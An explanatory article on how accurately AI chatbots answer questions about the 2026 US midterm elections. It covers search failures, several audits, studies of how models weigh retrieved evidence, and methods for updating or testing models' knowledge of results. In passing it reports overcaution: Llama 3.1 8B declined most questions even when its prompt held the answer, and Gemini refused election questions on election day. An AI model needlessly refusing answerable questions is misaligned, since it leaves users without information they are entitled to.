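The experiment is more severe than ordinary search because the model gets a single document, about a line long, whereas a search returns several pages that may disagree. Ahmed and colleagues also tested a filter that ranks recent documents higher, on sets of one current and two outdated documents. The filter cut the rate of newly wrong answers by 4.6 to 10 points when the dates were accurate and by much less when they were missing. Wrong dates could push the outdated documents up the ranking.

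The risk also varies with a model's training cutoff. A model with a June 2026 cutoff has not seen the midterm results, so its answer depends heavily on which pages it finds. A model trained on text through 2027 may know that Sherrod Brown won in Ohio, but search could make it switch to a wrong answer after it reads an old profile of Husted.

Search results can also mislead models on election night, while votes are still being counted. Zhang and colleagues found that models search more often than they open pages, so they often answer from the short extracts in the search results. An extract from a live results page can show a candidate ahead but omit that officials have counted only a third of the votes.

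### Bad pages believed, good pages rejected

Web search can return pages that were never correct. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, traced several chatbot errors to voter-guide websites, many of which appeared to be AI-generated. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district, copying the error from myvotega.com. The site's owner, who described it as "a small beta site" and was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it, has since corrected the page.

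False claims from users were less of a problem in ISD's audit. The six models refuted 91% of the misleading claims in the English prompts and affirmed 1%. They did best on well-known fraud claims about past elections, which fact-checkers had covered at length, and worse on vaguer concerns. Only Grok refuted a claim about ballot harvesting in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues therefore warn that the results may not extend to new or local claims. A rumour about a count in the week after 3 November 2026 would be both new and local.

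*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compares how models handle good and bad evidence. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from documents that software fetches for the question. Seven models judged whether claims were true, first from their weights alone and then with a document. The team repeated each test ten times.

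One set comes from fact-checking collections, and GPT-4o wrote false versions of its genuine evidence by swapping names or reversing the meaning. Another set contains 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025, all after the models' cutoffs, that the models had judged wrongly without evidence. The table uses the paper's error rates before and after the models saw the evidence, and combines claims on which a model was confident with claims on which its verdict varied between runs.

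| Model | Kept a right verdict despite false evidence | Corrected a wrong verdict given accurate evidence | Accepted accurate evidence about post-cutoff news |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70% | 43% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 52% | 26% |
| Phi-4 | 49% | 53% | 25% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 32% | 89% |
| Mistral-7B | 62% | 27% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 27% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31% | 34% | 97% |

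The last column is closest to the election case. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-4 were given an accurate source and still judged about three quarters of the true claims to be false. A model like that could be given a report that Brown had won in Ohio and still answer that he hadn't.

Llama 3 8B's 97% is less impressive than it looks because every claim in the news set is true, so a model that tends to answer "true" whenever it sees supporting text will score highly. When the evidence was false, the same model changed 69% of its correct verdicts. A tester would also need to include false claims about recent events, such as "Jon Husted won the Ohio special Senate election" paired with an article reporting Brown's victory.

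Confidence had no consistent effect on how models treated news. DeepSeek-V3 accepted accurate evidence for 47% of the claims it had judged the same way in all ten runs and 68% of the others, while the figures for Qwen3-32B were 91% and 79%. Larger models seem to do better. Sun and colleagues' score, which is positive when accurate evidence corrects a model more often than false evidence misleads it, rose from −0.66 for Llama 3 8B to 0.50 for Llama 3 70B. Most of the seven models are small or old, so these rates are a poor guide to today's leading chatbots, although GPT-5.5's results with outdated documents show that a strong model can still rely on the wrong source.

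Sun and colleagues propose running the model several times with the evidence and several times without it. If the answers from memory are clearly more consistent, the system uses memory; otherwise it follows the evidence. When half the evidence was true and half was false, this method reached 57% to 63% accuracy in six models. That was the best or close to the best of the methods tested in five of the six, but not far above the 50% expected from a coin toss. The method could also make answers about elections worse, because if a model names Husted in every run without evidence, the system might discard an accurate report that contradicts it.

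### The 2026 audits of chatbots

Three large audits tested chatbots on the midterms before election day.

ISD's test had 15 ordinary questions and 5 misleading ones for each of ten states, in English and Spanish. Six models answered each question once, giving 2,400 responses. The ordinary questions covered topics such as mail voting, registration and identification. Seven analysts, with help from a language model, checked the answers to these questions against official sources. In English, 16% of the answers were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate, for a total of 29% after rounding.

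GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%. Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61% and 66%. Muse Spark twice gave election day as 4 November. GPT-5.5 gave the fewest citations, 95% of them to government sites. Gemini gave three times as many, 38% of them to government sites.

Models also gave a fact less reliably when it was only part of the answer. In Utah, a mail ballot without the voter's four identification digits can still count, because officials can check the signature instead. When ISD asked about the digits directly, 10 of 12 responses explained this. Three broader questions about mail voting required the same information, but only 4 of 36 responses included it.

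In an audit for the *Washington Post* published in October, Schaul and Duncan asked six chatbots to make voter guides for addresses in every US county, and analysed more than 3,000. The chatbots gave no congressional district in 48% of the guides and the wrong one in 22% of the rest. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist, and Claude presented candidates for state office in Wyoming as the nominees for the US Senate. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ were wrong most often, on more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made fewer mistakes mainly because they usually gave no district.

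Amazon identified a cause for the errors and paused Alexa's voter guides. OpenAI and Anthropic cited their partnerships with Democracy Works, which supplies official voting information. Google described its automatic checks against trusted data, Microsoft promised to look into the results, and Perplexity declined to comment. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, did not respond.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on the largest audit, which was done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good and covered 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 competitive races. The researchers took the questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the wording matched what people type. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss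 a deadline or a required step. Across all subjects, 5.1% of answers had at least one clear factual error. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

McQue (2026) reported the findings for NPR the day before the vote in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Anthropic argued that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had obtained similar results through the website. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers.

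### Why the error rates differ

The figures range from 5% to 48%, mostly because the audits count different things.

Chatbots named a district in 52% of the guides in the *Post*'s data, and 22% of those districts were wrong. The error rate is therefore 22% among guides that named a district, about 11% among all guides, and 59% if guides that named no district also count as errors. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, wrote that the chatbots got basic information wrong "at rates as high as 48 percent", but 48% is the share of guides that named no district.

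ISD's 29% includes correct answers that left out something a voter would need. Without those, 12% of the English answers it tested were outdated or inaccurate, close to the 13.9% in Gardner's sample. In both audits, ChatGPT did much better than Claude on voting rules. That shared result is better evidence than either audit's overall figure, though the audits tested different questions at different times.

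The questions differ in difficulty too. Finding the district for an address takes boundary data, which a general web search may not return. ISD picked states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or disputes, so its rate should be higher than a national average. ISD also asked each question only once, so the small differences it found between models could be due to chance.

ISD queried five of its six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the safeguards and special election links in the public apps. It collected its data in June, before the companies had finished preparing for the autumn. Testers have to use the apps to find out what voters see, but the developer interface is better for measuring the model with search, and Anthropic's objection matters less in that case.

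### Asking who won

Most of these questions were about rules, dates and candidates. Even an October answer about the projected winner can't show whether a chatbot would get the actual result right. A chatbot could answer every question about registration deadlines correctly and still name the wrong senator a month later. Search should do better on winners than on voting rules, though the audits don't test this. Thousands of pages report who won a Senate race, while a voting rule may be on a single county website.

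Gardner announced two more sets of prompts, including one for after the election that covers winners, legal disputes and final results. Accuracy figures from that set would be the closest thing to a search-enabled version of the midterm test.

The evidence from 2024 is also indirect. The *Fortune* report showed that Google's Gemini refused to answer questions about elections on election day, so its responses reflect a policy rather than a failed search. Cen and colleagues collected responses before and after election night but did not design their questions to test knowledge of the result.

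Errors also occurred on older results. Fast Company's *how ai chatbots could improve civic engagement in the 2024 election* mentions a *Washington Post* test from the summer of 2024 in which Alexa could not correctly name the winner of the 2020 election. The article also describes a test in which the journalist Julia Angwin and the Princeton professor Alondra Nelson asked five leading models about matters such as registration requirements, and half of the responses were inaccurate. The 2026 audits found lower error rates, but used different questions and marking rules.

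A test run while votes are being counted needs an answer key that changes over time. Between 3 November and 3 December 2026, the right answer to "Who won Minnesota's 1st Congressional District?" was that the Associated Press had not called the race. A chatbot that named Jake Johnson as the winner on 10 November was guessing or relying on an early count, even though he went on to win. The tester has to record the time of each question and compare it with the time of the call. ChatGPT's live vote counts complicate this unless the tester uses the developer interface.

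### Running the midterm questions with search

To find out why a search-enabled model fails, the tester should also ask it the same 100 questions offline, and save its search queries, the pages it received and their dates. For example, a wrong answer of "Jon Husted" to the Ohio winner question could come from a poor query, an outdated page or an error the model also makes offline.

| Search record | Likely cause |
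|---|---|
| No queries | The model relied on its training |
| Only articles from before 3 November | Search returned old pages |
| A page that wrongly reports a Husted victory | The model trusted a bad page |
| The AP's report that Brown won | The model kept its earlier belief or misread the page |

If the search returned both an old article and the AP report, the tester can remove the old article and ask again. If the answer changes to "Brown", the old article caused the error. If the answer stays the same, the tester can give the model only the AP report, as Sun and colleagues did with their news claims.

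Some right answers also need checking. If the model got the question right offline, the search may not have helped. And if the tester has published the questions with their answers, the model may find the answer key. The tester can prevent this by keeping the questions private until the test is over, and can check the saved pages to see whether it happened.

Finally, the tester should include questions that depend on the result without asking for it, because of what happened with Utah's ballot rule. A chatbot that correctly answers "Who won in Ohio?" might still help a user draft a letter to Senator Husted in February 2027, even if he had lost. The letter request doesn't ask about the election, so the model may not search.

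## What does a right answer show about whether a model's knowledge was updated?

Suppose a model correctly answers that Sherrod Brown won Ohio's special Senate election. It may have learned the result in training, read it in its instructions, found it on the web or guessed. Only training changes what the model can answer from its weights, and even then it may have learned only the winner's name. Updating its knowledge requires that the new fact, and what follows from it, replace the old one wherever an answer depends on it.

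### Results that developers put in the prompt

Anthropic publishes some of the instructions that Claude receives at the start of each chat in its apps. Anthropic's *system prompts* runs to October 2025 and includes a note on the 2024 presidential election for Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The note's main sentence is "Donald Trump won the presidency over Kamala Harris", and the note tells Claude to mention the election only when it is relevant.

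Sonnet 4 had probably learned the result anyway. Willison (2025) points out in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* that Anthropic lists March 2025 as the end of the model's training data, four months after the vote. The prompt gives an earlier date for reliable knowledge, the end of January 2025, and tells Claude neither to agree with nor to deny claims about later events. Willison suspects that models had learned to reject Trump's false claim to have won in 2020 so thoroughly that they needed a forceful reminder that he won in 2024.

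Anthropic did not add a similar note for the midterms, at least at first. The version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) dated 9 November 2026, six days after the vote, describes the export controls of June 2026 but contains no midterm result. If Opus 5 named Brown with search off, the answer could not have come from that prompt. It could have come from another one, because according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version, used in some chats with search turned off. None of the versions applies to the developer interface.

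### Telling the routes apart

| Source of the right answer | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Training data | The model is also right through the developer interface, with no tools or instructions, and can give details such as the margin |
| System prompt | The model is right in the app with search off, but not through the developer interface |
| Search | The model is right only with search on, and the saved pages contain the result |
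| Guess | A similar model whose training ended before the vote is right about as often, and details are wrong or change between attempts |

These checks work better on a set of questions than on one, as *In-Cell Learning* (2026) shows. It tested a small model on the winners of 28 Formula One races before teaching it the results, and the model got 21.4% right. The paper attributes this to guessing, since the races had only five different winners. The model scored zero on 35 recent missions by the launch company Rocket Lab, but it scored zero on 14 older ones too, so its failure on the recent missions reflects their obscurity rather than a training cutoff.

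A tester can't always tell where a right answer came from. When Sonnet 4 names Trump as the winner in Anthropic's app, the result is in both the prompt and, almost certainly, the training data. Testing through the developer interface can show that the model can answer without the prompt, but not which source produced the answer in the app. A tester also can't tell whether a model learned one result from a single article or guessed it correctly. The answers also don't show whether the developer trained a new model on newer text or trained an existing one further.

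### What updating requires

*Memorization vs. Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) proposes that a model should keep both the old and the new fact, and use the new one whenever a question is about the latest state of affairs. This rule suits elections better than the division used in studies described by the survey *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (2025), in which a model should keep facts that never change, remove outdated facts and acquire new ones. A model shouldn't remove an old election result, because it is still true that JD Vance won Ohio's Senate election in 2022, even though Jon Husted held the seat in October 2026.

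An election result also combines two kinds of fact that *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) tests separately: facts about subjects a model knows nothing about, and facts that contradict what it already knows. For a model with a June 2026 cutoff, "Brown won the 2026 special election" is new information, because nothing in its training text gives another winner. But "Brown holds the seat" contradicts that text, which repeatedly names Husted as the senator. The model could therefore learn the winner easily and still name Husted as the senator.

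An updated model should meet four conditions:

- The fact survives rewording and translation.
- What follows from the fact changes too.
- The past stays intact.
- Unrelated facts are unharmed.

The test below checks all four for the Ohio race and suits a model trained on text through spring 2027. The last column shows how a model could pass the first question and fail the other nine.

| | Checks | Question | Right answer | Possible wrong answer |
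|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Winner | Who won the special US Senate election of 3 November 2026 in Ohio? | Sherrod Brown | None: the model passes |
| 2 | Rewording | Whom did Ohio voters choose in November 2026 to finish JD Vance's Senate term? | Sherrod Brown | Jon Husted |
| 3 | Reversal | What office, if any, did Sherrod Brown win in November 2026? | US senator for Ohio | None |
| 4 | Translation | Question 1, in Spanish | Sherrod Brown | Jon Husted |
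| 5 | Office-holder | Who held Vance's former Senate seat on 1 February 2027? | Sherrod Brown | Jon Husted |
| 6 | Majority | Which party had the Senate majority on 1 February 2027? | The Democrats | The Republicans |
| 7 | Indirect use | List the Republican senators from the Midwest on 1 February 2027. | A list without Husted | A list that includes Husted |
| 8 | Past office-holder | Who held Vance's former Senate seat on 1 November 2026? | Jon Husted | Sherrod Brown |
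| 9 | Past result | Who won the US Senate election of November 2022 in Ohio? | JD Vance | Sherrod Brown |
| 10 | Unrelated fact | Who won the election for governor of Ohio in November 2022? | Mike DeWine | Sherrod Brown |

The answers to questions 5 to 7 assume that the winners take office on schedule, so the tester should check those answers in February 2027. The answer to question 6 depends on results in other states as well as Ohio.

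Questions 2 to 7 detect a change that is too narrow, and questions 8 to 10 detect one that is too broad. Both kinds are necessary. A model with a June 2026 cutoff would probably get questions 8 to 10 right without knowing anything about the vote, so a score of 3 out of 10 is not evidence of updating. A model that answered "Sherrod Brown" to everything would score 4.

Even a score of 10 out of 10 would not prove that the model worked out any consequences. By spring 2027, thousands of pages will refer to "Senator Sherrod Brown" and to the Democratic majority, and the model may have learned each answer separately. To test whether learning one fact changes a model's answers about others, researchers therefore have to control its training data.

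### Editing one fact at a time

Early work on this question used knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights to replace a single fact, such as the holder of an office. Two benchmarks from 2023 examined the effect on related facts. RippleEdits tested whether they changed too, and MQuAKE used multi-hop questions, which take a chain of facts to answer. "Which party does the holder of Vance's former seat belong to?" is a two-hop question, because the model has to connect the seat to Brown and Brown to the Democrats.

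*New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) summarises this line of work as finding that editing often produced wrong effects on related facts and incoherent answers to multi-hop questions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites evidence that training a model on "A is B" does not teach it "B is A", which is why question 3 starts from Brown and not from the election. *PropMEND* (2025), which proposes a new way to spread an added fact to its consequences, reports that earlier studies found existing methods largely lacking.

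The tests may cause some of these failures. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, point out that part of MQuAKE uses invented changes to fixed facts, such as moving the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania. That edit contradicts much of what a model has read about the country, including its place in European football. For 38% of the edits in this part, the subject and the original answer appear together in at least 1,000 Wikipedia articles. When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on edits to heavily documented facts like these, it correctly answered only 18% of questions about related facts.

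Another part of MQuAKE uses real changes of political office from 2021 to 2023, such as Rishi Sunak becoming British prime minister. These edits are realistic, but newer models learned the same facts in ordinary training, so the test no longer shows whether an edit worked on those models.

### Training models on invented news

Invented but plausible news avoids both problems. Park and colleagues wrote 75 such items and five questions on what follows from each. In one item, the runner Andres Patel sets a 100-metre record of 9.50 seconds, and a question on it is who the fastest man is. Models with at least 3 billion weights answered well when the news was in the prompt, but poorly when Park and colleagues instead trained them on the news item itself.

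A better method was to have the model write questions about the news, answer them with the news in the prompt, and then train on the questions and answers alone. In mathematics and coding, this worked almost as well for larger models as putting the news in the prompt, but the gains were generally smaller in other subjects, including political events. Putting the news item before the questions and answers in the same training text removed almost all the benefit, probably because the model could copy the answers from the news item and had little to learn. Election reports often open with the result and then discuss its effects, so a model may learn less about those effects than we would expect from the number of reports.

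Li and Goyal measured the gap between recalling a fact and using it. They chose 1,000 subjects, such as people, companies and places, and had GPT-4o invent a change to one fact about each, along with five news articles reporting it. They mixed these with about 48 real articles per subject. After checking that Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B accepted the old facts and rejected the new ones, they trained both models on the whole collection.

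The direct questions were multiple choice. One version offered the new fact and three false options, and in the other, one of the false options was the old fact. The indirect questions asked for lists and did not name the subject. As an example, Li and Goyal describe a model that has learned that the clothing chain H&M left Russia but still recommends its shops in Moscow. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

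| Training on the news | Chose new fact over false options | Chose new fact when old one was an option | Used new fact in a list | Used old fact in a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 41.5% | 17.3% | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| With articles reworded in other styles | 41.1% | 19.7% | 0.3% | 77.7% |
| With the model's own earlier text on the subject placed first | 60.7% | 45.1% | 0.8% | 83.2% |

Mistral 7B did only slightly better on the lists, using the new fact in 1.1% to 3.0% of answers. Li and Goyal had written those questions about changes that both models got right in the multiple-choice tests, so the models had learned the facts but rarely used them. This is like passing question 1 of the Ohio test and failing question 7.

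Putting the right articles in the prompt raised the share of answers that used the new fact to about 70%, but 25% still reflected the old one. However, there were only 60 indirect questions, and both models are small by current standards.

A model can also name the right winner in a direct answer for reasons that are partly made up. Li and Goyal read 100 of the reasoning texts that led to correct multiple-choice answers. A quarter just copied the options, and only about a third of the examples contained no invented detail.

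Zheng and colleagues invented events for 2030 to 2035, including elections, and used several existing methods that look up facts to put the relevant ones in Llama 3.1 8B's prompt. The model declined to answer 73% of the questions and got only 17% right. Developers train models to decline questions about events they cannot know, and here the model declined even when its prompt contained the answer.

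The paper's own method trains the model to prefer correct answers over outdated ones, invented ones and needless refusals, and includes questions the model should decline. It raised accuracy by about 14 points over earlier methods. If an updated model responds "I don't know", a tester should therefore check whether it lacks the fact or is declining a question it could answer.

### Training models on real text from after the cutoff

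In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), Öncel, Ali and colleagues took six open models with 1 to 8 billion weights and trained them further on real web pages collected after each model's cutoff. They then tested the models on Daily Oracle, the set of questions drawn from daily news. Five of the six models scored higher on events both before and after the cutoff, and general abilities hardly changed. They conclude that models can learn new material without catastrophic forgetting.

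The average combines many changes in both directions. OLMo2-7B, the model that gained most, went from wrong to right on 26.0% of true-or-false questions about events before its cutoff, and from right to wrong on 9.3%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 8.2% and 8.5%. Some losses may have occurred because the new training damaged existing knowledge, which questions 9 and 10 are meant to detect.

Others are probably just guesses that changed. OLMo2-7B also went from right to wrong on 13.1% of the true-or-false questions about events after its cutoff, and before the new training it could only have guessed at most of those. If a model guesses at random before and after training, a quarter of its true-or-false answers will go from right to wrong by chance. Random guessing on about half the questions would therefore explain the whole loss:

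0.52 × 0.25 ≈ 13%

When a tester compares two versions of a model on two-candidate races, a single answer that changes from "Husted" to "Brown", or back, is weak evidence that the model has learned or forgotten the result.

The gains are ambiguous too. Öncel and colleagues asked about news published after their last batch of training pages. Five of the six models still improved, by 0.028 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.043 on the main set of post-cutoff questions. The researchers take this as evidence that the models had not simply memorised articles. It also suggests that much of the improvement came from better background knowledge, which improves guesses, rather than from learning what had happened.

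The result on older facts probably depends on the mix of pages. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in these collections were new. Earlier crawls had already visited the rest, so the training repeated much of the old material along with the new. Training a model only on articles about the midterms would not protect older facts in this way.

### Asking a model to forget

Researchers can also examine how a model stores old and new facts by telling it to answer as of an earlier date. The FinDendro study found that this instruction changed the models' stated knowledge but not their actual knowledge. Other studies show where the later knowledge still appears.

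Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, told three models to act as though their knowledge ended on a given date. Some questions were directly about a later change. Others were about something a later event had influenced, without mentioning that event. For a model told to act as though its knowledge ended in October 2026, a direct question about the midterms would be "Who won Ohio's special Senate election?" and an indirect one would be "Can Senate Republicans pass a bill without Democratic votes in 2027?" The table shows how often the models answered as though they did not know about the later event.

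| Model | Direct questions | Indirect questions | Indirect, with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 39% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 51% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% | 62% | 61% |

The first two columns are not strictly comparable, because the direct questions had two options and were easier to get right by chance. The last two columns use the same questions, and GPT-4o did much worse with reasoning. Asai and colleagues suspect that reasoning leads a model to recall relevant facts from after the date. Having the model restate its cutoff and recall relevant earlier facts before answering raised Llama's figure on the indirect questions from 39% to 59%.

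The wording of the instruction also matters. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" worked better than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", although both set the same limit. The instruction also worked better before the question than after it. Leading models asked to describe Twitter as of May 2015 still mentioned Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of the company and its new name, X. Ding and colleagues then trained two small models to judge whether an answer used only facts available by a given date, which cut leaks of later information by 42 and 38 percentage points.

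A test for leaks is only informative if the model knows the later fact. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore first asks each question without a date limit and counts only the ones the model gets right. Its 304 dated events include elections and exclude anything that someone could have predicted. It tested older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found more leaks when the limit was close to the event and when a model knew more of the later facts.

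So a date instruction can't replace a model with an earlier cutoff when a tester wants to measure guessing.

Li and Goyal found that a newly added fact had almost no effect on related answers. In these studies, however, knowledge of later events affected answers even when the question did not mention those events and the model was told to ignore them. The difference may come from how the models learned the facts. Five articles reported each of Li and Goyal's invented changes, whereas major events appear many thousands of times in a model's original training text, along with their causes and effects. If so, a model's knowledge of an election becomes coherent mainly because people have written about its consequences.

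### What a freshness score measures

A freshness score is a model's accuracy on questions about recent events, most of which resemble question 1. It depends mainly on how recent the training text is and how thoroughly it covers those events. A developer could raise the score by training a new model on text through 2027, with articles about Senator Husted and Senator Brown mixed together. That model would never have learned one answer and then replaced it, so a high score would not show how well it revises old knowledge.

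The tester can get a better measure from the same 30 winner questions by following each with a question about who held the seat on 1 February 2027, and counting the follow-up only where the model named the right winner. Suppose Model C names 28 of the 30 winners and gives the right office-holder for 14 of those 28 seats (50%). Model D names only 12 winners but gives the right office-holder for 11 of those seats (92%). Model C has the higher freshness score, but Model D's knowledge is more consistent.

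Model D's 12 races are probably the ones with the most coverage, so the tester should compare the two models on races where both named the winner. To learn whether further training changed a model, the tester must also ask the version from before that training the same questions. For a commercial model, that is possible only while the developer still offers the old version.
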